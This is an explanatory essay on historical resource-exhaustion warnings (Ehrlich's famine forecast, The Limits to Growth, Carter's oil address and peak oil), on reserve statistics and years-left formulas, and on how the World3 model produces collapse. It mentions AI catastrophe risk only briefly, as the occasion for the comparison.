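# Resource-exhaustion warnings from The Limits to Growth to peak oil, and the comparison with AI risk

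## What was predicted and how widely it was believed

A resource-exhaustion warning is a claim that people are using up food, land, minerals or fuel faster than supply can keep up, and that hardship or collapse will follow. Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply and that hunger and disease keep the population down. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that Britain would have to mine ever deeper and more expensive coal seams, and that it would lose its industrial lead once its coal was no longer cheap.

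A much larger wave of such warnings ran from the late 1960s to about 2013. Scientists and governments warned of mass famine within a decade, a worldwide industrial collapse during the twenty-first century, and an early and permanent fall in oil production. Several of the predicted events did not happen by the dates given. Other predictions are still disputed, and their dates have not yet passed. People now also cite these warnings in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some researchers hold that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and one reply is that well-informed people have calculated that a catastrophe was coming before and were wrong. The strength of that reply depends partly on what the earlier forecasters claimed, which often differs from what people remember.

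Much of the disagreement depends on the difference between a forecast and a conditional warning. A forecast is a prediction of what will happen, allowing for whatever people do in the meantime, while a conditional warning is a prediction of what will happen if they do nothing. A forecaster therefore has to estimate adaptive responses, which are changes in behaviour, technology or policy that a growing danger brings about and that reduce the danger. Someone who issues a conditional warning can leave these responses out, and usually hopes to provoke them. If a famine never comes, a forecast of it was wrong, but a conditional warning may have been right and useful, which also makes the warning much harder to test.

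### Four warnings and their dates

Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, gave the bluntest warning. He began *The Population Bomb* (1968) with the sentence "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*, a hostile obituary in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes this wording from the 1968 prologue. A Los Angeles Times column gives the period as "the 1970s and 1980s", apparently from a later printing that extended it. In a 1971 speech, Ehrlich said he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000, and he expected the United States to be rationing water by 1974 and food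 by 1980.

The prologue is a forecast in the strict sense, because Ehrlich considered whether people could respond in time to prevent the famines and concluded that they could not. He proposed population control, "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail", but did not claim that it would avert the famines of the coming decade. The columnist in the Los Angeles Times is right that Ehrlich called mass deaths unavoidable under even the best policies. The 1968 text therefore does not support his admirers' later defence that a prophet issues a warning so that people will heed it and escape, although some forecasts do fail because people believed them and acted (the usual term is a self-defeating forecast).

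Four years later, *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) gave a warning with a far longer horizon. It presented to general readers the results of World3, a computer model built by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The team had studied population, food, industry, pollution and nonrenewable resources as one system at the request of the Club of Rome, an informal association of scientists, industrialists and civil servants that first met in April 1968 at the invitation of Aurelio Peccei, a manager at Fiat. They concluded that if growth continued on its present trends, the world would reach its limits within the next hundred years, and that the most probable result would be "a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline in both population and industrial capacity". They also concluded that people could alter the trends and reach a stable condition,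 and would have a better chance the sooner they began.

The book's central scenario, the standard run, carries the relationships of 1900 to 1970 forward unchanged. It ends in overshoot and collapse, meaning growth past what the world can sustain, followed by an involuntary fall. The modellers left the vertical scales off their graphs and kept the time axis vague because they thought the exact timing meaningless. They said only that growth would end well before 2100. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, later placed the standard run's collapse about midway through the twenty-first century, and Herrington (2022), in *The Limits to Growth model*, describes a sharp decline within the first half of the century.

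The book is therefore a conditional warning, and Meadows and colleagues insisted that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction". The warning assumed that nobody would deliberately limit the growth of population and capital, but it allowed for other responses. Meadows and colleagues also ran the model with doubled resources, recycling, strict pollution control, higher crop yields and perfect birth control, and growth still ended before 2100 each time. A critic who points to new technology therefore has to argue that the modellers underestimated its effect.

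*The Limits to Growth* did not predict collapse by 2000, though many people believe it did. Turner, then at the Australian research agency CSIRO, traced the error through newspapers, peer-reviewed journals, textbooks and teaching material for children. Environmental advocates repeated it too. The United Nations Environment Programme said in its 2002 *Global Environment Outlook* that the book had concluded the world would collapse by 2000.

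The mistake does have a source in the text, a table in which Meadows and colleagues listed how many years the known reserves of nineteen minerals and fuels would last. People often confuse reserves with resources. A resource is all of a material thought to exist in the ground, while reserves are the part that people have found and can extract profitably at current prices with current technology. If consumption kept growing at its recent rate, known reserves of gold would last 9 years, petroleum 20 and copper 21. A reader who adds those numbers to 1970 gets exhaustion well before 2000. But the next column assumes five times the known reserves and gives 29, 50 and 48 years, and the modellers warned that real availability would depend on factors much more complicated than either figure. Turner complains that critics quote the first column and ignore the second.

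Two other passages mention the end of the century. One quotes another source's warning that silver, tin and uranium might be in short supply by then, even at higher prices. In the other, the modellers themselves expected "a desperate land shortage before the year 2000" if population growth and the land needed per person stayed as they were. They added that each doubling of yields would delay the shortage by about thirty years. The book therefore makes conditional claims about near-term scarcity, which its critics could fairly examine, but it does not predict a collapse in 2000.

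Governments also issued scarcity forecasts in the 1970s, after the Arab oil embargo of 1973 had left American drivers queuing for petrol. The most prominent came in *The Energy Problem*, a televised address on 18 April 1977 in which President Jimmy Carter (1977) told Americans that the oil and gas that supplied 75 percent of their energy were "simply running out". The world was using about 60 million barrels of oil a day, and demand was rising by about 5 percent a year. If that growth could continue, he said, it would use up the world's proven reserves by the end of the 1980s. He said production could probably keep rising for another six or eight years, but "sometime in the 1980's, it can't go up any more."

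Carter mixed conditional warnings with a plain forecast. He said that "if we fail to act soon", the country would face a social and political crisis, with consequences ranging from closed factories and soaring inflation to a threat to free institutions. But he presented the ceiling on world production as unavoidable, telling his audience, "We have no choice about that". His proposed policies were meant to lower demand to fit the ceiling, and he did not suggest that higher prices or new fields might raise it.

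President Carter also ordered a broader study, *The Global 2000 Report to the President*, which the Council on Environmental Quality and the State Department delivered in 1980. Its opening sentence predicted that "if present trends continue", the world in 2000 would be more crowded, more polluted and more vulnerable to disruption. The report assumed that existing policies would continue, so its warning was also conditional.

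The last of the four warnings was peak oil, the claim that world oil production would soon reach a maximum set by geology and then decline. The idea goes back to M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, who predicted in 1956 that United States output would peak in the late 1960s. In 1969 he moved the date to the first half of the 1970s. Output reached a high in 1970, which made Hubbert famous, and later writers adopted his bell-shaped curve of production over time as their model. Vaclav Smil, an energy scholar at the University of Manitoba, points out in IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalyptic Thinking* that output in 1970 was nearly 20 percent above Hubbert's figure and that his dates for a world peak, 1990 or 2000, were both wrong.

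The idea of peak oil reached a wide public in 1998, when the geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère published an article on the end of cheap oil in *Scientific American*. According to Smil, they and others, including Kenneth Deffeyes and L. F. Ivanhoe, expected world oil production to peak in 2000 or 2003. Deffeyes later predicted that the peak would fall on Thanksgiving Day, 24 November 2005. Expectations of what would follow varied widely. Ivanhoe wrote of an "inevitable doomsday" and economic implosion. Richard Duncan, an electrical engineer, thought that falling oil output would return humanity to hunting and gathering.

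A more sober version came from *Peaking of World Oil Production* (Hirsch, Bezdek and Wendling, 2005), a study for the US Department of Energy. Hirsch and colleagues explained that a peak is not the same as running out, since it typically comes when about half of the recoverable oil in a reservoir is still in the ground. They collected twelve predictions of the peak. Six sources put it at or before about 2010 or shortly after 2007. Later dates included 2016, from the department's own statistical office, the Energy Information Administration, and 2025 or later, from Shell. Campbell now predicted about 2010 and Laherrère 2010 to 2020, both later than the dates Smil reports for them. Hirsch and colleagues said only that the peak would come "soon", meaning within twenty years.

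| Warning | Claim | Stated date | Forecast or conditional warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich, *The Population Bomb*, 1968 | Hundreds of millions starve and the world death rate rises | The 1970s | Forecast: no crash programme can prevent it |
| Meadows and colleagues, 1972 | Growth reaches its limits; population and industrial capacity then probably fall suddenly | Within 100 years, so by about 2072 | Conditional on continued growth trends |
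| Carter, April 1977 | World oil production stops rising and demand overtakes it | The 1980s | Forecast for the production ceiling; conditional for the national crisis |
| *The Global 2000 Report*, 1980 | A more crowded, polluted and fragile world | 2000 | Conditional on present trends |
| Campbell, Deffeyes, Laherrère and others, from about 1998 | World oil production peaks for geological reasons, then declines | 2000 to 2005 at first; later dates up to 2020 | Forecast |
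| Hirsch and colleagues, 2005 | The peak brings a severe shortage of liquid fuels | Within 20 years, exact date unknown | Forecast for the peak; conditional for the damage |

### How far people believed them

According to Turner, The Limits to Growth (1972) sold millions of copies and was translated into 30 languages. Sales are the easiest evidence of belief to find, but also the weakest, since people buy books they disagree with. Turner also says that nobody adopted the book's recommendations for fundamental changes in policy and behaviour, which suggests that many readers accepted its warning but few accepted its recommendations.

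The standing of the people involved shows that the alarm was respectable before *The Limits to Growth* was published. None of the Club of Rome's roughly seventy members held public office, but its leaders included the scientific director of the Organization for Economic Co-operation and Development and the head of the Japan Economic Research Center. In 1969 U Thant, Secretary-General of the United Nations, had warned that UN members had "perhaps ten years left" to deal with the arms race, the environment and the population explosion before these passed beyond control. *The Limits to Growth* opens its introduction with his statement.

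Belief in Ehrlich's warnings harmed people. The column in the Los Angeles Times, drawing on an article by the journalist Charles Mann, credits Ehrlich with inspiring governments, United Nations bodies and foundations to push birth control and sterilisation. In Egypt, Pakistan, South Korea and elsewhere, health workers' pay depended on how many contraceptive devices they inserted. Programmes in Mexico, Bolivia, Peru, Indonesia and Bangladesh sterilised millions of people, often under coercion. The column is a polemic, and one book cannot have caused all of this, since India had begun a national family-planning programme in 1952, before the book appeared. Still, the scale of the programmes shows that officials believed the danger was real.

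Carter's address is better evidence for belief at the top of a government, because he attached an expensive plan to it. Apart from preventing war, he said, energy was the greatest challenge the country would face in his listeners' lifetimes. Carter set targets for 1985:

- growth in energy demand of less than 2 percent a year, and gasoline consumption 10 percent below its 1977 level
- oil imports of 6 million barrels a day in place of a potential 16 million
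- a strategic reserve of one billion barrels
- coal output up by about two-thirds, to more than a billion tons a year
- insulation in 90 percent of homes, and solar energy in more than two and a half million houses

Eleven days later, in *National Energy Plan Message of the President*, Carter (1977) called the energy crisis invisible and said it "grows steadily worse--even when it is not in the news".

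Official interest revived as oil prices rose in the 2000s. The US Department of Energy's catalogue lists its Office of Fossil Energy as the sponsor of *Peaking of world oil production*, a study by Robert Hirsch and two co-authors. They admitted that most past predictions of a peak had been wrong, but said they were taking up the question again because geologists now had a massive worldwide drilling database, each exploratory well was finding less oil despite better seismic methods, and many credible analysts had become pessimistic. Their main argument was that preparation had to begin more than a decade before the peak, whose date nobody knew, because replacing half of the American car fleet would take 10 to 15 years and building plants for substitute fuels would take at least as long. Roscoe Bartlett, a Republican congressman from Maryland, discussed the study on the House floor the year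 it came out. In his speech, *Peak Oil*, for which he had sixty minutes, he stressed that the Department of Energy had paid for the work and that a prestigious organisation had done it.

In February 2007, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, addressed its report *Crude Oil* (2007) to six House members from both parties, including Bartlett. GAO reviewed existing studies, convened an expert panel with the National Academy of Sciences, and found that most estimates put the peak between 2007 and 2040. Alternative fuels and vehicle technologies then supplied the equivalent of about 1 percent of American petroleum consumption, and the Department of Energy expected them to displace no more than 4 percent by 2015. GAO therefore warned that an imminent peak and sharp decline could cause a worldwide recession. It asked the Secretary of Energy to lead a strategy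 for peak oil, and the Departments of Energy and the Interior generally agreed.

Some in the oil industry took the warnings seriously. The National Petroleum Council advises the US Secretary of Energy and draws its members largely from oil and gas companies. In *Summary of Discussions on the Occurrence of Peak Oil Production* (2007), its subcommittee on the subject judged that concerns about a shortfall after the peak "have merit and warrant further consideration". Military planners went further in 2010. The US Joint Forces Command wrote that spare production capacity could disappear by 2012 and that the shortfall could approach 10 million barrels a day as early as 2015. A think tank of the German armed forces examined what a peak around 2010 would mean for security and expected the effects to appear 15 to 30 years afterwards.

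Read literally, these documents support less than the peak oil authors claimed. GAO's range of dates spanned more than thirty years, Hirsch and colleagues stated that no one knew the date with certainty, and even the Joint Forces Command wrote only "could". Officials accepted that an early peak was likely enough, and bad enough, to justify preparation. Because this was a judgement about risk, a late peak does not by itself prove it foolish.

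### Who disagreed at the time

Carter knew that many viewers were sceptical. He conceded that the gas lines of 1973 had gone, and many suspected oil companies of holding supplies back. Thirty years later, GAO found that federal agencies had no coordinated strategy for a peak and that, apart from some studies, they had designed none of their work specifically to deal with one. Activists had expected much more. According to *Why the Peak Oil Movement Failed*, an essay by a blogger who had written on the subject since 2006, the American branch of the Association for the Study of Peak Oil and Gas held conferences in Washington with members of Congress present and opened a lobbying office with a paid director. The movement counted on events to convince the public and politicians, but "the glorious day of public recognition never arrived", and no American political party would adopt the cause.

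Some experts disputed each warning when it was made. Ben Wattenberg attacked the population alarm in "The Nonsense Explosion" (*New Republic*, 1970), arguing that American birth rates were already falling while Ehrlich wrote about their rise. Soon after the MIT team published its book, the economist Peter Passell and two colleagues reviewed it harshly in the *New York Times*. Turner shows that the reviewers wrongly blamed the modellers for mineral figures that came from the US Bureau of Mines, and wrongly claimed that every simulation ended in collapse, although the book includes runs that reach a stable state.

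Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland, disagreed, and in 1980 he and Ehrlich bet on the inflation-adjusted price of a $1,000 basket of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, metals that Ehrlich had chosen. The loser would pay the change in price after ten years. The basket lost more than half its value, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07, according to Reason. Simon and the futurist Herman Kahn also rewrote the opening sentence of the government's *Global 2000 Report* in *The Resourceful Earth* (1984), which they edited. Their version said the world of 2000 would be less polluted and less vulnerable, and kept the original's condition, "if present trends continue".

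Peak oil had opponents from the start, and Hirsch and colleagues included some of them in their list of predicted dates. The energy economist Michael Lynch appears there with "No visible Peak". Cambridge Energy Research Associates, a consultancy co-founded by the oil historian Daniel Yergin, expected no peak before 2020. In 2006 Smil wrote that the obsession with an imminent peak had "all the marks of a catastrophist apocalyptic cult", and he expected very large volumes of oil to remain on the market through the first half of the century.

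Morris Adelman, an MIT economist who had studied oil markets since before the 1973 embargo, was the most thorough of the dissenters. He argued that forecasters misread the reserve statistics because reserves are a working inventory. Companies spend money to find and develop oil as they need it, and they have no reason to confirm a century's supply in advance. On that view, dividing reserves by yearly production does not show when oil will run out.

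## Reserve figures and the calculation of years left

Adelman's view of reserves as a working inventory is now standard among government geologists. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026), the American government's yearly mineral statistics, uses the same phrase. The size of the inventory depends on drilling costs, taxes, prices and demand as well as on what is in the ground.

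### How a reserve figure is made

A company that suspects a deposit drills into it, tests the samples, and estimates the deposit's size and metal content. Drilling the holes closer together makes the estimate more certain. The company then works out how much of the deposit it could extract at a profit. Ore counts as reserves only if the estimate is certain enough and the ore would be profitable to extract.

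Vincent McKelvey, director of the U.S. Geological Survey, set out the two points as a two-way table in an article in early 1972, the year *The Limits to Growth* appeared. The Bureau of Land Management's technical note *Classification of Mineral Reserves and Resources* recommended his system to specialists and non-specialists, and geologists still use what they call the McKelvey diagram. One axis shows how certain geologists are of a deposit, from those measured by drilling, through those inferred from nearby evidence, to those only supposed to exist. The other shows how profitable the ore is to mine, from profitable, through marginal, to currently unprofitable. Reserves occupy the corner where certainty and profitability are both high. Drilling moves ore toward that corner along the first axis, while a higher price or a better technique moves it along the second. Ore can also move back, because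 when the price of a metal falls, some reserves are no longer profitable to mine and stop counting as reserves.

Reserves are small compared with total resources. Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, puts world copper reserves at 980 million tons. Identified resources, which include those reserves, hold 1.5 billion tons, and geologists estimate that another 3.5 billion tons remain undiscovered. The estimated total has also grown. In 1970 geologists put the world's copper resources, discovered and undiscovered, at only 1.6 billion tons.

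### Why companies find only a few decades' supply

Exploration costs money now, and ore that a company will not mine for forty years earns nothing until then. At a discount rate of 8 percent, a dollar due in forty years is worth about 5 cents today. Companies therefore have a financial reason to explore more when reserves fall relative to production and less when they rise, as Goff (2025) describes in an essay on resource shortages. As a result, the number of years left tends to stay about the same even while production grows. For copper, it has remained basically unchanged over the 80 years for which an estimate is possible, according to *Another look at non-renewable resource exhaustion*.

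Keeping the number of years left steady still takes a great deal of exploration. If reserves equal s years of use and use grows at a yearly rate r, companies must add about 1 + r·s tons to reserves for every ton they mine. With 40 years of reserves and 2 percent growth, they must add 1.8 tons. Copper companies have added at close to that rate. Reserves were about 280 million tons in 1970, mines have since produced about 712 million tons, and 980 million tons remain in reserve, so companies added about 1.4 billion tons, or about two tons for each ton mined.

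Copper is still finite. But a company with forty years of reserves would report much the same figure whether the next century's ore was plentiful or nearly gone, so the figure is poor evidence of either abundance or scarcity. Meinert, Robinson and Nassar (2016), in *Mineral Resources*, conclude only that forecasts of a production peak caused by exhaustion within 20 to 30 years are invalid. They think natural disasters and politics could still interrupt supply at any time.

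### The two formulas

The simplest years-left figure divides reserves by yearly use:

s = reserves / yearly use

This static figure is correct only if use stays constant. If use grows, each year takes a larger bite than the last. When yearly use starts at U and grows continuously at rate r, total use over t years is U(e^(rt) − 1)/r. Setting that total equal to reserves and solving for t gives the exponential figure:

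t = ln(1 + r·s) / r

For petroleum, Meadows and colleagues started from known reserves of 455 billion barrels, a static figure (s) of 31 years and average growth (r) of 3.9 percent a year. Multiplying r by s gives 1.209. Adding 1 and taking the natural logarithm gives 0.793, which divided by 0.039 is 20.3 years. With five times the reserves, s becomes 155 and the result is 50.1 years. These results round to the book's figures of 20 and 50 years.

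Extra reserves seem to help so little because the number of years left rises only with the logarithm of the reserves. Multiplying petroleum reserves by five adds 30 years, and at 3.9 percent growth it could never add more than 41 years (ln(5)/0.039), however large the starting stock. Chromium, the book's own example, had a static figure of 420 years, which falls to 95 at 2.6 percent growth. Five times the reserves would extend that only to 154 years. Even if people had recycled every ton of chromium from 1970 onward, demand would have overtaken supply after 235 years.

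The mathematics is sound, but the formula holds the stock of reserves and the growth rate fixed, although companies and consumers change both all the time. The result is very sensitive to the growth rate.

### What happened to the minerals in the 1972 table

The table below compares the 1972 entries for five materials with recent figures and converts the metals to metric tons. The recent metal figures are U.S. Geological Survey estimates for 2025. The recent oil figures are for the end of 2020 and come from BP's statistical review, which the Energy Institute later took over.

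| Material | Reserves in the 1972 table | Growth assumed per year | Years left: static / exponential / exponential with 5 times the reserves | Recent reserves | Recent yearly output | Static figure now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11,000 tons | 4.1% | 11 / 9 / 29 | 66,000 tons | 3,300 tons | 20 years |
| Mercury | 115,000 tons | 2.6% | 13 / 13 / 41 | No estimate | 210 tons | None |
| Tin | 4.4 million tons | 1.1% | 17 / 15 / 61 | Over 6 million tons | 290,000 tons | Over 20 years |
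| Petroleum | 455 billion barrels | 3.9% | 31 / 20 / 50 | About 1,730 billion barrels | About 32 billion barrels | A little over 50 years |
| Copper | 280 million tons | 4.6% | 36 / 21 / 48 | 980 million tons | 23 million tons | 43 years |

The formula reproduces the printed results for gold, petroleum and copper, and comes within a year for tin. The printed mercury figures of 13 and 41 years are wrong by the book's own method, which gives about 11 and 38.

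Counted from 1970, the exponential figures for known reserves give exhaustion dates from 1979 for gold to 1991 for copper. The dates calculated with five times those reserves have also passed for everything here except tin, whose date is 2031. Yet gold mines narrowly set a production record in 2025, according to the estimate in the World Gold Council's *Total gold supply in 2025 increased 1% y/y*. At the 2025 rate reported in *Gold* (Sheaffer 2026), mines produce the equivalent of the entire 1970 reserve in less than three and a half years.

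Oil has also outlasted its entry in the table, as consumption and production figures alone show. At the 60 million barrels a day that Carter gave for 1977, the world would use about 22 billion barrels a year and exhaust the table's 455 billion barrels in 21 years. The world has produced oil at roughly that rate or faster for almost half a century.

Mercury is a different case because demand for it has largely disappeared. Sheaffer (2026), in *Mercury*, attributes the worldwide decline in its use to concern about toxicity. Digital thermometers, other kinds of battery and new ways of making chlorine have replaced it. Spain, which has the largest share of reserves in the 1972 table, stopped mining at the ancient Almadén mine in 2003. At current production rates, resources of about 600,000 tons would last for centuries, though the production figures are uncertain. The U.S. Geological Survey (2025)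 put world production in 2024 at 1,200 tons, and a year later cut that estimate to 212 tons. Either figure is a small fraction of the nearly 9,000 tons a year that the 1972 table implies.

Demand for tin hardly grew. The 1972 figures imply yearly use of about 260,000 tons, not far below today's output. *Tin* (Friedline, 2026) lists aluminium, glass, paper, plastic and tin-free steel as substitutes in cans and containers alone.

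For copper, it is possible to estimate how much each of the two fixed quantities mattered. Use in 1970 was about 7.8 million tons, so output of 23 million tons in 2025 means average growth of about 2 percent a year. At the 4.6 percent in the table, yearly use would have reached about 98 million tons. Putting the actual growth rate into the formula, with 1970 reserves unchanged, gives 27 years instead of 21, which would still have exhausted copper in the 1990s. New reserves therefore made the larger difference at first. But they would not have been enough by themselves. Had use really grown by 4.6 percent a year, the world would have used up all the copper it has mined since 1970, and all its present reserves as well, by about 2022. (Companies would no doubt have looked harder for copper in that case, and buyers would have paid more.)

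### Where the added reserves came from

Much of the growth in reserves takes place at mines and fields that companies already operate, rather than through new discoveries. As companies extract ore, they keep drilling around it, which extends the known deposit and turns doubtful resources into reserves. *Future availability*, a paper on metal supply, notes that a mining project's known metal can increase this way even while its production rises.

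Reserves include only what a company can get out, so better recovery adds to them even when the deposit is no larger. If an oilfield contains a billion barrels and its operator expects to recover 30 percent, a technique that raises this to 40 percent increases the field's reserves by a third. Higher prices also add reserves, by making poorer ore worth mining, but customers pay for the increase. Growth in reserves is therefore weaker evidence against the 1972 warning when it comes from a doubling of the price than when it comes from cheaper mining. World totals do not separate the two causes, and they can also mask signs of depletion at individual mines. Flanagan reports that lower ore grades reduced copper output at several American mines in 2025.

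Statisticians can also add reserves by changing what they count. The world total includes 100 million tons of copper for Australia, but only 27 million tons qualify under the stricter code that the country's stock exchange requires companies to use. The same choice changes its gold reserves from 13,000 tons to 4,500. Using the stricter copper figure would lower the world total by about 7 percent, so redefinition in Australia alone cannot explain why that total has more than tripled since 1970. The gap does show that some national figures are not strictly comparable. The U.S. Geological Survey compiles reserve figures from governments, companies and journals rather than measuring reserves itself, and it sometimes reuses an old national figure for years because nobody has supplied a new one.

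The most serious dispute over reported reserves concerns oil. During the 1980s, Kuwait, Iraq, Iran, the United Arab Emirates, Venezuela and Saudi Arabia, all members of the exporters' organisation OPEC, raised their combined stated reserves by roughly 300 billion barrels. Most of the increases came in sudden jumps, without discoveries on a matching scale. OPEC was considering reserves as one basis for production quotas, so each member had a reason to claim more. Peak oil writers concluded that much of the added oil did not exist, and they thought it suspicious that several countries then reported nearly the same total year after year while pumping billions of barrels.

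Defenders of the revisions answered that the foreign companies that ran these fields before nationalisation had kept their estimates low. Outside auditors examined Saudi Arabia's reserves before its state oil company sold shares in 2019 and arrived at a total close to the official one. The evidence for the other increases is still largely the governments' own statements. But even if all 300 billion barrels were fictitious, the remaining 1,430 billion would be three times the reserves in the 1972 table, so the objection does little to defend that table. It is a stronger objection to using current reserves to show that oil will be plentiful for decades.

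### Whether the table was a list of exhaustion dates

Defenders of *The Limits to Growth* reply that the table recorded what geologists knew in 1970 and illustrated how quickly growing use depletes a fixed stock. It was never meant to show when anything would run out. The French engineer Jean-Marc Jancovici, in his online summary of the book, points out that oil companies' declared reserves in 2000 equalled about 40 years of consumption, and nobody takes this to mean that the companies expected oil to run out in 2040.

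Much of the text supports him. The chapter is about exponential growth, and Meadows and colleagues present the exponential figure to show that the static one is "rather misleading". They define the exponential figure as holding only if current growth continues, and soon afterwards they warn about more complicated factors, naming ore grades, mining technology, demand and substitution.

Other sentences are harder to read as illustration. The Limits to Growth says that the exponential figure "gives the probable lifetime of each resource", and that copper "would actually last only 21 years" at the present rate of growth. Companies normally find more reserves, so a lifetime calculated from known reserves is not probable in the ordinary sense, and the word "actually" makes 21 years sound like the real answer. The book also discourages the reply that more will be found, saying that only a limited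 number of places remain to search for most minerals and that relying on large new discoveries "would seem unwise in the long term". A reader could understandably have come away from these pages expecting copper to run short in the 1990s, or by 2018 at the latest.

The same chapter includes a more careful calculation, which critics of the table seldom discuss. William Behrens, one of the book's four authors, modelled a mineral like chromium, with 400 years of reserves at the 1970 rate of use. In his model, technology at first keeps the price low as miners turn to poorer ore. Costs later rise faster than technology can offset them, and buyers use less chromium or switch to other metals. Mining almost ends after 125 years, with about 5 percent of the original stock still in the ground. Doubling the 1970 reserves delays this by only 20 years.

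Behrens allowed for prices and substitution, which the simple formula leaves out. But he started from the reserves known in 1970, and the only increase he showed was a doubling. The copper mined since 1970 and the remaining reserves already add up to six times the 1970 figure.

The modellers concluded from this work that if demand kept growing exponentially, most of the important nonrenewable resources would be "extremely costly" in a hundred years, whatever people discovered, invented or recycled. Gold, tin, oil and copper have lasted past their dates in the table, but that does not show whether this prediction, which concerns costs in about 2072, is right.

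## How the World3 model produces collapse

The years-left formula calculates separately when each mineral will run out. World3 simulates how a shortage in one part of the economy affects the rest, and in its standard run, industry collapses while there are still minerals in the ground.

World3 grew out of an earlier model by Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT who had developed system dynamics, a method for simulating companies and cities. In June 1970 he attended a Club of Rome meeting in Switzerland. According to Hayes (2012), he sketched a model of the world economy on the flight home and had a working prototype, World2, a few weeks later. Forrester published it in 1971 in *World Dynamics*. His former student Dennis Meadows led the team that built the larger World3.

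### Stocks, flows and loops

Hayes compares the diagram of a system dynamics model to the plan of an oil refinery, with tanks, pipes and valves. Each tank holds a stock, meaning a quantity that builds up or runs down over time, and the pipes carry the flows in and out. World3 has five sectors: population, food, industrial capital, pollution and nonrenewable resources. The rule for industrial capital is simple:

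capital next year = capital this year + investment − depreciation

Population follows the same rule, with births in place of investment and deaths in place of depreciation. Industry and farming add to the stock of pollution, and natural processes slowly remove it. The resource stock is used up over time, and nothing replenishes it.

Two reinforcing loops drive the growth. More capital produces more output, part of which becomes new capital, and more people have more children. Balancing loops limit growth. For example, if population grows faster than the food supply, food per person falls and the death rate rises. Meadows and colleagues included about a hundred such causal links.

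Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, a critique by an economist at Yale, writes the whole system as one equation:

Y(t) = F(Y(t − 1), Z, β)

Here Y stands for about 150 variables that the model calculates, Z for outside influences and β for fixed numbers such as the lifetime of farmland. The computer starts with values for 1900 and applies the rules repeatedly to calculate values up to 2100.

The modellers used one world population, one family of long-lived pollutants and one resource that stands for all minerals and fuels, so World3 cannot directly show aluminium replacing copper. They left out national borders, wars and epidemics.

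The evidence for the links varied widely. For resource use, the team had figures on steel and copper, and knew that the average American used about seven times the world average in 1970. They assumed that as other countries grew richer, their use per person would follow the American pattern, rising steeply and then levelling off. They had almost no evidence on how pollution affects lifespan, so they guessed that ten times the 1970 level would hardly shorten lives and that a hundred times would shorten them greatly. They kept this guess because other curves did not substantially change the model's general behaviour.

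### The standard run step by step

In the standard run, the world in 1970 still has about 95 percent of the resources it had in 1900, enough to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. Industrial output is growing exponentially, and every unit uses up some of the stock. As the stock shrinks, miners turn to poorer deposits, and each ton takes more machinery and energy to extract. A growing share of industrial capital therefore goes into obtaining resources and is not available to make anything else.

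An example with invented numbers shows why this can stop growth. Suppose a country has capital worth 300, which produces 100 a year, and it invests a fifth of that output, or 20. If 5 percent of the capital, or 15, wears out each year, the capital grows. Now suppose mining takes up a third of the capital. The rest produces only 67, investment falls to about 13, below the 15 that wears out, and the capital begins to shrink. The feedback loop then runs in reverse, as less capital means less output and still less investment.

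Food production falls next, because farms depend on industry for fertiliser, pesticides and machinery. Health services also decline. Population keeps rising for a while because a large generation of young people is reaching childbearing age. Then shortages of food and medical care push up the death rate, and population falls.

Meadows and colleagues wrote that World3 was valid only up to the point where growth ends and collapse begins. The model assumes that people's choices about family size, goods and services follow past patterns. The team expected people to revise those patterns greatly once income and population began to fall, but had no idea how. They therefore left those changes out of the model, which makes the plunging curves that made the book famous its least supported part.

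### Why delays turn a limit into overshoot

Growth can slow and level off at a limit without collapse if people feel the limit's effects early and respond at once. Overshoot requires a delay between crossing the limit and responding to it. The damage lasts if overshoot also lowers the limit, as when deer without predators strip their range of plants and the soil erodes.

World3 contains many delays. A newborn takes about fifteen years to reach childbearing age, and because of its age structure, a population can keep growing for up to 70 years after fertility falls below replacement. Some carcinogens take as long as 20 years to produce symptoms. Factories also take time to build, and farmland takes time to develop. *Tomorrow a call for limited growth*, a 1974 article in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, adds political delays, because people take time to notice the consequences of their actions, agree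 on whether those consequences are desirable, and then respond.

In a separate simulation of the insecticide DDT, Meadows and colleagues assumed that the world began cutting its use in 1970 and stopped using it in 2000. The simulated amount of DDT in fish kept rising for more than ten years after the cuts began, and did not return to its 1970 level until 1995.

The faster something grows, the further it overshoots during a delay. If it grows at 4 percent a year and nobody responds until 20 years after it passes a safe level, it reaches about 2.2 times that level. At 1 percent a year, the same delay takes it to only about 1.22 times that level. This is why the modellers thought slowing growth would do more good than raising the limits.

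### The other runs

The modellers tested that view by raising the limits one at a time. In the table, the second to fifth technology runs each include the changes from the runs above them.

| Run | Change | What ends growth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | None | The cost of obtaining resources |
| Doubled resources | Twice the 1970 stock | Pollution |
| Recycling | New material per unit of industrial output cut to a quarter from 1975 | Pollution |
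| Pollution control | Pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter from 1975 | Food shortage |
| Higher yields | Yield per hectare doubled from 1975 | Pollution, as industry grows fourfold |
| Birth control without the doubled yields | Only wanted births from 1975 | Food shortage, about 20 years later than with pollution control alone |
| All the above | Every technology together | Eroded land, depleted resources and pollution, before 2100 |
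| Stabilised world | Population constant from 1975 and capital from 1990, with new technology and spending priorities | Deliberate limits; no collapse by 2100 |

Doubling the resources changes the cause of the collapse. Industry uses up the extra stock in a few more years of growth, and by then it is releasing more pollution than natural processes can absorb. Herrington calls the later version of this run "business as usual 2". The result depends on the part of the model with the weakest evidence. The team admitted that nobody knew how much pollution the earth could absorb, and the death rate in this run depends partly on their guess about lifespans.

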